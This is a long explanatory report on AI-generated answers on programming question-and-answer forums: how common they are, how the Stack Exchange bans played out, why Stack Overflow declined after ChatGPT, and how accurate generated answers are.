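Liu measured a small part of this loss by comparing two copies of the archive. Of the 3.55 million answers in the September 2023 copy, 4,663 had disappeared by April 2024, too few to change the results. On sites with a lot of code, the deleted answers from after ChatGPT's release used the marker words nearly twice as often as those that survived, which suggests that moderators were removing generated text. The comparison misses answers that moderators deleted before September 2023, including those deleted in the first months of the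 bans.

### Later estimates and other sites

Shin and Son studied answers on Naver Knowledge iN, the most popular question-and-answer site in South Korea, which covers every subject. They combined their three best detectors and set the threshold so that fewer than 1 percent of human answers in the test would be flagged. This flagged 5.2 percent of the 1.46 million answers. That average includes more than two years before ChatGPT, when the quarterly share stayed below 1.6 percent. The share rose to 26.9 percent in the third quarter of 2023, then moved between 8 and 21 percent through the third quarter of 2025, when the data end.

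At these levels, false positives matter much less. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human answers, those errors could make up a quarter of a 4 percent estimate, but only a small part of a 20 percent one. Naver also differs from Stack Exchange in that users can earn an expert badge by answering questions and use it to sell lectures or consultations. About 14 percent of the flagged answers came from badge holders, compared with 10 percent of the others, so some of the people posting generated answers may have been advertising themselves.

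Reddit figures are lower, partly because of how researchers obtained them. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 popular Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They excluded comments under 250 tokens, which left 9 million of 38 million, and counted a comment as generated only if its detector score was at least 0.99. Generated text was rare overall, but in July 2023 it reached 6.3 percent of the remaining comments on r/askscience, where scientists answer the public's questions. On r/politics it never exceeded 1.3 percent. The researchers suggest that people use models more where the aim is to supply an answer than to express an opinion.

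The most recent estimate covers web pages of all kinds. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24 percent of those online in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. They corrected for detector errors with a version of the formula above that lets the error rates vary with language, type of site and length of text. They used pages from before 2022 to help estimate how often the detectors flag human writing. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

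Forum answers may not have followed the same trend, because the web estimate includes pages that a model only edited, and most web pages have no moderators. Even so, the growth makes it unsafe to assume that figures from 2023 still hold. The share was 27.5 percent on the sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 percent on the most central ones. This resembles Liu's finding that small sites with little editing had the largest rise in marker words, though neither study tests whether the cause is the same.

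None of these studies gives a separate figure for machine learning sites. Liu's results offer little basis for estimating one, because a site's subject was a poor predictor of the rise in marker words. The share of questions containing code explained only 3 percent of the variation between sites. For a site such as Cross Validated, how often people revise their answers would probably be a better guide than the site's focus on statistics.

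### What changed on the sites that banned them

The bans on Stack Exchange created a natural experiment, because the sites' own decisions produced groups that researchers could compare. Eighteen of the network's nearly 180 communities had bans by April 2023. Ma, He and colleagues matched communities with and without bans on eight characteristics, including their age, their number of questions a day and whether their subject was scientific or technical. This left 15 with bans and 85 without. They then used difference-in-differences to compare weekly activity between November 30, 2022 and April 8, 2023. That period ended before the company's order of May 2023, so moderators were still free to enforce the bans.

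The bans seem to have reduced the number of generated answers that readers saw. Before the bans, a detector flagged similar shares of answers in communities that later adopted them and in those that didn't. Afterwards, the share fell sharply in communities with bans and rose slightly in the others. People may have stopped posting generated answers, or moderators may have deleted them. Some moderators used detectors themselves, so part of the fall may also come from the removal of human-written answers that detectors tend to flag.

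The main results are below, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The changes in questions are approximate percentages, and the changes in acceptance are in percentage points.

| | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | +13 (4 to 22) | +6 (−9 to 21) | +22 (13 to 31) |
| Share with an answer accepted within eight hours | −3.3 (−6.2 to −0.4) | −0.7 (−3.6 to 2.2) | −6.7 (−11.6 to −1.8) |

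The number of answers per question did not change measurably in any group.

A typical community in this group received only about 15 questions a week, so a 13 percent increase is about two more. Only about 17 percent of questions had an answer accepted within eight hours to begin with, so a fall of 3.3 percentage points cut that share by about a fifth.

Neither effect was statistically significant in science and technology communities, which would include the machine learning sites, but the bans may still have had an effect there. The confidence interval for questions runs from a 9 percent fall to a 21 percent rise, so the data are compatible with an increase as large as the average or a moderate decrease.

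The overall result is also less secure than the results for other subjects, because the communities adopted their bans at different times. The standard method can compare a community that banned generated answers in February with one that banned them in December, even though the December ban may still be changing the second community. When Ma, He and colleagues compared communities with bans only with those that did not yet have one, the overall effects were no longer significant. In non-technical communities both effects remained, with questions up by about 17 percent and quick acceptances down by 11 points.

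Ma, He and colleagues argue that questions increased because a ban makes a forum more attractive to people who want a human answer. Two annotators rated ChatGPT's replies to 1,612 questions from across the network. The number of questions rose mainly in communities where those replies were less reliable, and quick acceptances fell mainly where they were more reliable. The fall in quick acceptances makes sense if contributors had been using ChatGPT to answer easy questions quickly.

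The researchers also argue that questions rose because people value social contact, but their evidence is weak. The estimated increase was 11 percent in communities whose questions use more social language and 14 percent in the others. Only the 11 percent increase was statistically significant, because the 14 percent estimate was less precise. A direct test found no significant difference between the two.

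Fewer quick acceptances don't necessarily mean worse answers, since some askers may have accepted generated answers that were wrong. Questions in the non-technical communities also became longer and more subjective, which probably made them slower to answer. But quick acceptances fell mostly where ChatGPT was relatively reliable, which suggests that at least some of the lost answers had been useful.

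Bans may also change how people write. In *Unraveling the Impact*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan studied the content of Stack Overflow answers after its ban. They checked their results against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and an experiment with 440 participants. In the experiment, contributors who could not use generated content compensated by displaying their own knowledge more prominently. Readers might find such answers more explanatory or merely more impressive.

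### Why another study found that bans did harm

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, studied the same bans and reached a more negative conclusion. They found that sites with bans had fewer and worse questions and answers, and resolved fewer questions. In their account, some of the human answers that replaced the banned ones were even worse, and losing good answers then discouraged people from asking good questions.

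Ma, He and colleagues also found that fewer questions had an accepted answer soon after posting, but the studies disagree about whether bans led people to ask more or fewer questions. The choice of sites probably explains much of this disagreement. Ma, He and colleagues describe the earlier study's data as dominated by Stack Overflow, which is absent from their own matched sample. A result driven by one very large programming site may not hold for small communities about language or cooking.

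Stack Overflow is also the site where the effect of a ban is hardest to isolate. Wang and Zheng used a generalized synthetic control, which combines data from sites without bans to estimate what would have happened to a site with one. The combined data must match the site's history before the ban. On Stack Overflow, that history includes only five days of ChatGPT, too few to show how strongly programmers would respond to it. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have reduced the number of questions on Stack Overflow by 20 percent, but reduced it by only 5 percent on the comparison sites because it was less useful for their subjects. An analysis that could not adjust for this difference would attribute the remaining 15 percent to the ban.

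Ma, He and colleagues avoid much of this problem by leaving out Stack Overflow and matching technical communities with other technical ones. But they typically have only about five weeks of data from before the bans, and their estimates for technical sites are imprecise. Their study gives reasonable evidence that bans led to more questions and slower solutions in non-technical communities in early 2023. For programming and machine learning forums, it remains unclear whether the bans changed how many people asked or answered questions.

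Both studies compare sites with a ban to sites without one, but a forum could also allow some use of models. According to a University of Florida summary, Qiu and Shan found that AI tools could increase participation in answering questions, but that participation fell when people relied on the tools too heavily. The researchers recommend moderate use over an outright ban.

Newer data from Stack Exchange will not easily resolve the disagreement, because the sites without bans now have a disclosure rule. Stack Exchange announced in its *February 22, 2024 Update* (2024) that notices telling users to cite any AI-generated content would become the default across the network. A researcher who repeated the comparison today would be comparing sites that ban AI-generated content with sites that require users to disclose it.

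## What has happened to the forums since chatbots arrived?

The number of questions posted on Stack Overflow each month fell by about 99%, from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 969 in September 2026. The site had been shrinking for years, but it shrank much faster once programmers could ask a chatbot instead, and AI very probably caused most of the fall. Easy questions disappeared fastest. Most people who get a machine answer to a programming question now get it in a private chat, where no other reader can correct it.

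### The monthly count

Stack Exchange lets anyone query its public data through a tool called the Data Explorer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these monthly totals from a query on data up to October 24, 2026:

| Month | New questions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 | 109,120 | 53% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 8.6% |
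| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2.0% |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 0.8% |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

The monthly number of questions fell by an average of 7 percent a year from its peak to November 2022. It fell by 77 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, then by another 77 percent in the next nine months. In October, users had posted 808 questions by the 24th, a pace that would give about 1,040 for the month.

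The query counts only questions that still exist, so a month's total keeps falling as people delete questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the July total at the time, but by late October that total had fallen by nearly a fifth, to 1,175. The total for March 2014 fell by only 35 over the same period, presumably because most of the deletions from that month happened long ago. Cornelißen suggests that the real decline is steeper than the table shows, since older months have had more time to lose questions. Either way, the correction is small compared with a fall of more than 99 percent.

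At first, readers left more slowly than writers. Stack Overflow said in 2023 that its traffic was about 5 percent lower than the year before, with a 14 percent drop in April that it linked to OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Gergely's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* Weekly posts fell by about a third in the first six months after ChatGPT's release.

### How much of the fall did AI cause?

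The best evidence comes from those first six months, when researchers could still find similar forums whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four other sites. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming forum, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were Mathematics and MathOverflow, because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at advanced mathematics. They used difference-in-differences and gave each site its own straight-line trend to avoid attributing a decline already under way to ChatGPT.

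A preprint later published in the journal PNAS Nexus estimated that ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by an average of 15.6 percent up to early June 2023. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 25 percent. For questions alone, the estimated fall was about 11 percent and was not significant at the 5 percent level. The estimated effect on posts grew over time, reaching about 25 percent by the end of April. The journal version, published in 2024, leads with a fall of 25 percent within six months. The preprint already contained that figure, so the new headline probably reflects a choice to report the later effect instead of the average.

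The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which would make the estimate too small. But Stack Overflow's moderators were deleting generated answers during these months, and the public data omit deleted posts. Some of the apparent fall in posts may come from the ban, which could help explain why the estimate for questions alone is smaller.

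Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, found that visits and questions fell on Stack Overflow, especially on topics that ChatGPT handled well, while developer communities on Reddit showed no such decline. Newer users were the most likely to leave. The researchers suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities, whereas people came to Stack Overflow mainly for an answer.

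Critics of Stack Overflow have other explanations for its decline, and some are partly right. The number of questions had almost halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points to competition from video and, from around 2020, from programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was more relaxed. But the site received only 969 questions in September 2026. If the earlier average decline of 7 percent a year had continued, it would have received about 82,000, and a straight line through the same two points gives about 66,000.

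The preprint shows a similar break in posts. Weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, a drop of roughly 7,000 each year, and then fell by another 20,000 in six months. The researchers call the later drop more than five years' worth of decline. By their figures it is about three years' worth, which is still a sharp change.

Many programmers blame the site's treatment of newcomers for its decline. In an online discussion that Cornelißen describes, people complained about quickly closed questions, duplicate notices and a rough tone towards beginners. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu reports that strict moderation from 2014 onwards led to nearly half of new users' questions being closed or downvoted. This could explain much of the slow decline before 2022, but not why it sped up suddenly after ChatGPT's release. Mathematics and MathOverflow, which also belong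 to the Stack Exchange network and can close questions, did not decline as sharply in the same months.

Strict moderation may still have made the later fall worse. A beginner whose last question was closed had more reason to try a chatbot than one who got a friendly answer. If so, the two causes worked together, and it makes little sense to assign each a fixed percentage of the decline. The moderator strike and the company's AI deals, which Scholtz and colleagues link to a divided community, may also have driven people away, but they came after the sharp decline had begun.

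Nobody can repeat the original comparison for the years since 2023, because programmers in China and Russia now have capable chatbots and models have become very good at mathematics. The Chinese, Russian and mathematics forums therefore no longer show what would have happened without AI. The case that AI caused most of the later decline rests on the decline's timing and size, and on the lack of another explanation for either. The decline may also reinforce itself, because people have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer.

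### Which questions disappeared

Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, counted posts on Stack Overflow in the five months before ChatGPT's release and the five months after it:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 674,425 | 578,115 | −14% |
| Questions with an answer | 424,808 | 329,412 | −22% |
| Questions without an answer | 249,617 | 248,703 | −0.4% |
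| Answers | 543,533 | 425,391 | −22% |

Almost the entire fall was in questions that somebody answered. People may have asked ChatGPT the questions that the forum would have answered, and kept posting the harder ones. Or volunteers may have been leaving too, so a larger share of the remaining questions went unanswered. The counts fit both explanations, but later work on question difficulty supports the first.

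In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 questions a day about the programming language Python over five years, 54,600 in all, and had a language model label each as basic, intermediate or advanced. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Because the model might misjudge difficulty, the researchers also counted the separate paths through the code in the questions. The average was stable in the year before ChatGPT and rose afterwards.

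These are shares of a collapsing total, so advanced questions became rarer too. If the Python percentages hold for the whole site, basic questions fell 99 percent between November 2022 and December 2025, from about 36,600 to 280, and advanced questions fell 86 percent, from about 16,400 to 2,200. People had stopped asking most of the hard questions in public as well, although Han and colleagues describe complex knowledge as persisting while easy knowledge erodes.

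For the early months after ChatGPT's release, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the average number of upvotes or downvotes that posts received in their first five weeks. They concluded that ChatGPT was replacing good posts as well as bad ones. Questions could still have become harder over this period, because a basic question can be as clear and useful as an advanced one.

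Han and colleagues also expected people to stop asking about subjects on which models had plenty of training data. They used the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions on a subject as a rough measure of that data. Common subjects did lose share to rare ones, and the most widely used programming languages showed the largest shifts. In 2023, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had similarly found that posts about Python and JavaScript fell more sharply than posts on the site as a whole.

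The researchers also argue that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely confined to common subjects. Their numbers support this only weakly. After ChatGPT, the trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags (the labels that users attach to questions) and by 0.11 points for rare ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Rare tags made up only about 0.2 percent of all tags in use, so the estimate for them was bound to be less certain.

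Questions about AI itself went against the trend. The tag "openai-api", for questions about using OpenAI's models from one's own code, rose almost nineteenfold, from 0.008 percent of all questions to 0.150 percent. Han and colleagues use it as an example of a subject with little earlier data. Models may indeed have had little training data about it, but demand for help also grew because many more programmers were using OpenAI's products. Even at 0.150 percent, a month with 4,166 questions would include only about six with this tag. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs such as neural networks on graphics cards, also appeared to increase in the 2023 preprint, though not significantly.

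The loss of basic questions matters more for new tools than for old ones. Someone learning Python's loops can still find thousands of good threads, and another question would often have been a duplicate. A machine learning library released this year has no threads on its basics yet, and few people will now ask those questions in public.

### Who stopped answering

A forum also needs people who answer questions. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped Stack Overflow users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. Of the 926,739 users who had posted, about 95 percent had done so fewer than ten times. Among the rest, the researchers identified those who mostly asked questions and those who mostly answered them, using a threshold of 80 percent for each.

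In the following year, the regular answerers posted fewer answers, though askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more, but askers accepted a smaller share of their answers. These answers also became more similar to those OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions. This fits earlier accounts of newcomers pasting in answers, although similar wording does not prove that a model wrote any particular answer.

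The study's method could produce part of this pattern even if ChatGPT had no effect. Anyone who asks questions at least 80 percent of the time in one year is likely to have a more ordinary mix of questions and answers in the next. In any year, some people who answer a lot will have less time to do so the following year. The researchers sorted users by their behaviour up to the day before ChatGPT's release, so these ordinary changes would begin at the same time as any effect of the chatbot. Repeating the procedure on an earlier year would show how large these changes are.

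Amir (2026) reports in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* that AI drove expert contributors away from Stack Overflow. One possible reason, given by Huxiu, is that generated answers make it harder for experts to get recognition for their work. Experts might also leave because there are fewer questions to answer, but Da Silva and colleagues' counts suggest that this was not the whole cause at the start, since the number of answers per question fell from 0.81 to 0.74. Deleted generated answers and harder questions could account for some of that drop.

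### The company's reply

Stack Overflow's senior vice president of community argued in a blog post on October 29, 2026, which Slashdot quotes at length, that critics predicting the site's death have confused "a change in how people access knowledge" with the loss of the knowledge itself. An answer that developers now see in their code editor may still have come from a Stack Overflow post. The company sells this material for training and improving models, and it has moved much of its business to tools for managing knowledge inside other companies. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, similarly said that "Stack is far from dead" in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026). Many of the developers in the same article thought of the site as an archive.

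The company is right about existing knowledge. Its 36 million answers are still online, and models have learned from them. But those answers don't replace the questions people no longer ask. At the current rate, the archive gains about 12,000 questions a year, an increase of 0.05 percent, compared with about 1.3 million a year at the November 2022 rate. Cornelißen notes that people now post very little about new frameworks and versions, and that nobody yet knows whether models can make up for this by learning from documentation and code.

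Stack Overflow could also succeed as a company while its forum is nearly inactive. Selling data and private tools may keep it in business, but those sales do not give a learner with a new problem a public place where people will answer.

### Where developers ask now

According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83 percent of respondents look for answers by searching online and 70 percent ask an AI. Some of those who search also get AI-generated answers, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Sixty-four percent of respondents visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16 percent visit more often to check the sources of AI answers.

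These figures probably understate the move away from the site. Our World in Data warns that the survey is not a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see it. Programmers who have stopped visiting are the least likely to answer.

Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in a smaller survey from early 2026, only 1 percent of developers relied on AI alone, while 58 percent combined it with technical documentation and 50 percent combined it with Stack Overflow. Many developers are also cautious. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common view, held by 48 percent, was that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

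Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of people learning to code who use AI also rose, from 63 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025. The share who trusted its accuracy fell from 49 to 37 percent, but the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which would have drawn some people away from "trust" anyway.

Stack Overflow now receives so few new questions that generated answers there can reach only a small part of this audience. If every question in September 2026 had received two answers, all written by a model, the site would have gained 1,938 generated answers. About 11,700 people in the 2026 survey, a tiny fraction of the world's programmers, said that they ask an AI. If each of them asked just one question a month, they would receive six times as many answers in chats. Readers still find older generated answers in the archive, and other forums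 receive new ones, but private chat is now the usual way to get a machine answer to a programming question.

### What a public thread adds

People who ask a chatbot get a reply in seconds that deals with their own code, and nobody closes their question as a duplicate. They can also keep asking for a simpler explanation without embarrassment. Kim and colleagues point out that this is worse for everyone else, because the community neither examines these exchanges nor keeps them in a searchable archive.

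In a public thread, one person's correction can help later readers. Suppose an answer contains an error that one reader in 20 would notice and point out in a comment. If 100 people read the thread one after another, there is a 99 percent chance that somebody will comment, and on average about 80 will arrive after the warning. If the same 100 people get the answer in private chats, about 95 will miss the error.

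This works only if people both read and write comments. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), reading or voting on comments ranked first among the activities that interested visitors, while writing comments ranked seventh. If only one reader in 200 would point out the error, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so falls to 39 percent. With ten readers, it would be only 5 percent. The benefit therefore shrinks as a forum loses visitors, even for questions still posted there.

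Threads also contain information that a chat reply usually lacks. An old answer has a date, and a comment below it may warn that the solution stopped working in version 3. Several people can propose different causes, as happened in the Keras thread on validation accuracy. In a chat, the learner sees only the causes the model mentions and has to know enough to ask for others.

Some public discussion has moved elsewhere, so the decline on Stack Overflow overstates the loss of public discussion overall. Cornelißen recommends asking questions about open-source software on the project's own forum or on GitHub Discussions, where others can find the answers. Several people can check an answer in a Discord or Telegram group, but someone with the same problem two years later is much less likely to find it through a search engine.

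Chat users can catch many coding errors by running the code. A false explanation of working code is harder to catch because the program still runs correctly. In a public thread, someone who knows the real mechanism can object to the explanation.

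## How accurate are generated answers, and do readers notice the errors?

In 2023, about half of ChatGPT's answers to a sample of Stack Overflow questions contained an error, and programmers who examined some of the answers overlooked the errors in about two in five of the wrong ones. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, so the figures do not describe the models people use in 2026. Most answers to ordinary programming questions are now probably correct, though nobody appears to have repeated the test on current models. Human answers on the same forums also contain errors, and some are out of date. Better accuracy weakens the first argument for the bans, but it does not show whether the answers explain anything.

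### Counting errors in 517 answers

Kabir and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and balanced them by popularity and age. They pasted each question's title, text and tags into a new chat, kept the first reply, and checked it against the accepted human answer, documentation and tutorials. A reply could differ from the accepted answer and still count as correct.

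Two of the researchers labelled the replies sentence by sentence. At first they agreed poorly, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote their definitions and tried again until they reached 0.83, then split the remaining replies. The labelling took about 216 hours.

Incorrect information appeared in 52 percent of the replies. One wrong sentence was enough to make a whole reply count as incorrect, so a reply with working code and a single misused term would fail, as would one that was wrong throughout. The share of replies that would have failed to solve the asker's problem was presumably lower.

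The researchers also judged 77 percent of the replies too wordy. On average, ChatGPT's replies were 25 percent longer than the human answers. Nearly half of the wordy ones repeated themselves or the question, and others added unnecessary background or went off topic.

### Misread questions and broken code

The researchers sorted the errors into four types. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a reply could contain several.

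| Type of error | Share of incorrect replies | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | The reply misunderstood the question |
| Factual | 36% | It contained a false statement, such as a wrong account of what a function does |
| Code | 28% | The code did not work or gave the wrong result |
| Terminology | 12% | It used a technical term wrongly |

A conceptual error could make a reply useless even if every statement in it was true. One user asked why the file upload area on a web page was not appearing. ChatGPT's reply covered file paths and server permissions, which matter only once the upload area appears. The human answer was to add a missing identifier to the upload field.

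Code errors affected only about 15 percent of all replies. Nearly half of these errors were logic errors, and another 39 percent were incorrect uses of functions and libraries, some of which did not exist. Only 2 percent were syntax errors, so the code usually looked valid. One reply contained a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10, which is impossible, so the program would skip the loop without any error message.

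Running the code would reveal an invented function, but it may not reveal faulty logic unless the programmer knows what the result should be.

The type of question made little difference to accuracy, but popularity and age did:

| Questions | Incorrect replies | Wordy replies |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 55% | 60% |
| How-to | 53% | 87% |
| Conceptual | 52% | 84% |
| Most viewed | 45% | 84% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 72% |
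| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 83% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 58% | 71% |

Accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree between debugging, how-to and conceptual questions. Popularity and age did have statistically significant effects, probably because the model had seen more training text about older and more popular subjects. If so, a learner asking about a new machine learning library was more likely to get a wrong answer than one asking about a familiar part of Python.

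### An invented Git command

Ma, Chen and colleagues, who built the SOGPTSpotter detector, print one wrong ChatGPT answer in full. The question is about Git, a program that records successive versions of a project as commits. A user had committed the wrong files but not yet sent the commit to the shared server, and wanted to undo it.

ChatGPT recommended running "git delete commit", which would supposedly remove the last commit permanently without changing the user's files. It gave numbered steps for opening a terminal, going to the project's folder and running the command. Git has no such command, so anyone who tried it would get an error message.

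Most of the answer would have been right with a different command. A branch in Git is a label attached to its latest commit, and "git reset HEAD~1" moves the label back by one commit without changing the files on disk. But Git normally keeps the abandoned commit for some weeks, so "permanently" was also wrong. A user would discover the invented command within seconds but might never notice the mistake about permanence. Someone who had committed a password could wrongly believe it was gone from the computer.

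The human answer printed beside it is shorter. It is correct and useful, but a reader would learn little from it about how Git works. The writer recommends correcting the set of files and then running "git commit --amend", which replaces the last commit with a new one. The writer warns against doing this after sending the commit to the server, but does not explain that other people may already have built on the old version. Amending also changes only the latest commit, although the question's title asks about "commits".

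### Did programmers notice the errors?

Kabir and colleagues showed 12 programmers, 11 of them students, pairs of unlabeled answers in the same format, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. Each had 20 minutes and rated the answers to about five of the eight questions, which gave 56 pairs of ratings.

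The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time and failed to recognise 39 percent of the incorrect answers. On average, though, they rated the human answers as more correct, giving them 4.4 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.2. They also correctly identified ChatGPT's answer about 81 percent of the time.

Seven of the 12 participants said they had believed wrong answers because the explanations seemed logical and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. One said of ChatGPT's style, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." All 12 tested code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors when checking would have meant setting up a program or reading long documentation.

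These percentages are imprecise. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so the participants probably judged about 35 wrong answers in all. If those judgements were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong answers they missed would run from about 23 to 55 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same few people judged the same five wrong answers, and one unusually convincing answer could have changed the result. The researchers found no significant link between overlooking errors and knowing the subject, but a study of 12 people could have detected only a very strong one.

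When participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, that answer was wrong 77 percent of the time. Five of the eight answers were wrong, so the figure would have been about 63 percent even if participants had chosen at random. The result suggests that they were poor at telling ChatGPT's good answers from its bad ones, but not that errors attracted them.

People might miss more errors in ordinary use. The participants knew they were judging the answers, and each had a human answer for comparison, which four said had helped. Someone in a private chat has neither advantage, but they may have more than four minutes and a real project to try the solution in.

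### Why other early studies found better results

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*, tested text-davinci-003, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT. One of the researchers checked its answers to 200 questions about Python and JavaScript and judged between 71 and 75 percent of them accurate. The two teams judged answers differently, which probably explains part of the contrast with the other study's 52 percent incorrect. The answers from text-davinci-003 were also 66 percent shorter on average than the human ones, which left less room for errors.

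In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance*, Kabir, Hassan and colleagues (2023), led by a different Kabir, asked 30 Java developers to compare answers without knowing who or what had written them. The developers preferred ChatGPT's answers in 203 of 300 ratings, or 68 percent.

The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. The Java questions came from threads that programmers had cited in their own projects, so they were probably well known, and most asked for code to do a common task. ChatGPT was much less reliable at fitting solutions into existing code. When the researchers asked it to make 48 changes to existing Java files, only 22 were correct.

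Da Silva and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA-2 both did poorly on questions about frameworks and libraries, which include many machine learning questions. However, the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled the accepted ones, and a correct answer can differ from the accepted one.

### How accurate are current models?

Kabir and colleagues also gave 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong to its successor, GPT-4, which answered six correctly. If GPT-4 made no new mistakes on the other questions, its error rate on the full set would have been about 37 percent. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no comparable error rate appears to exist for 2026 models, nor does any such test on a machine learning forum.

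*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The study used 363 Stack Overflow questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design electronic circuits. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 each answered a share of the questions, and 19 engineers compared their answers with the accepted human ones.

| | Models' answers | Accepted human answers |
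|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Padded with unnecessary material | 69.1% | 5.8% |
| Preferred for readability | 58.3% | 35.1% |

The models' answers contained the whole accepted solution 51 percent of the time, part of it 41 percent of the time, and none of it 8 percent of the time. These figures are not error rates, because a model may solve the problem in another way, and a reply that includes the accepted solution may also include wrong ones. Hu and colleagues describe the models' content as correct, but they did not run the code or otherwise test this. The engineers could also see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced their ratings.

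The study shows that current answers can be correct and still unhelpful. A language model counted an average of four separate solutions per reply, and five or six in GPT-5.4's replies. An answer with that many, like the reply that listed eight possible causes for the dropout problem, may well include the right one, but the learner still has to work out which it is. Wordiness seems to have improved less than accuracy, since the engineers found padding in 69 percent of replies and Kabir and colleagues had found 77 percent too wordy, although the two teams used different definitions.

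Tests on old forum questions may also overstate models' accuracy, because the answers were often in their training data. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2024 on 482 questions linked to open-source Java projects. Language models scored the replies from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the accepted answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 6.97 on questions from before its training ended and 5.97 on later ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 and 5.44, respectively. Some replies to older questions repeated the accepted answer almost word for word.

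The researchers attribute the drop to memorisation, but the later questions may also have been harder, because Han and colleagues found that basic Python questions were disappearing from Stack Overflow over the same period. Either way, a model's score on famous old threads poorly predicts how well it will answer questions nobody has asked before.

Other tests give mixed results. On the short factual coding questions in *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), GPT-4o scored 50.7 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 67.2. Both scored 55.6 on machine learning, but that score seems to be based on very few questions. For *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models questions that programmers had raised while reviewing code in real projects. On average, 58 percent of the responses contained false statements. That average includes weaker models, and the questions were about the details of particular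 projects, but even the best models answered at most two questions completely correctly in every trial.

Models can also answer questions that forum users could not. *UQ* (2025) collected unsolved questions from Stack Exchange and used an automated check to pick out promising model answers. Experts or the original askers then judged answers to 91 of the questions and accepted 10, including one from Stack Overflow and one from the network's statistics site. The other 81 were wrong even though they had passed the automated check. The questions were among the hardest on the network, and the models were from 2025.

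Most people don't ask follow-up questions that might correct errors in the first answer. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, analysed 587,568 coding chats from April 2023 to July 2025, of which 8.7 percent were about machine learning. In 81 percent of the chats, the user left after the first reply. In longer exchanges about the same Python program, the share of replies with undefined variables rose from 23.5 to 32.8 percent over five turns. Some of these were probably not mistakes, because a variable can appear undefined when a reply shows only the changed lines.

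Nobody knows exactly how far the error rate has fallen. By one researcher's count, a model from 2022 accurately answered more than 70 percent of a sample of Python and JavaScript questions. Today's models are far better and can often run code before they reply. Readers can reasonably expect a correct answer to an ordinary question, but they have reason to be more careful when asking about a new library or the details of their own project.

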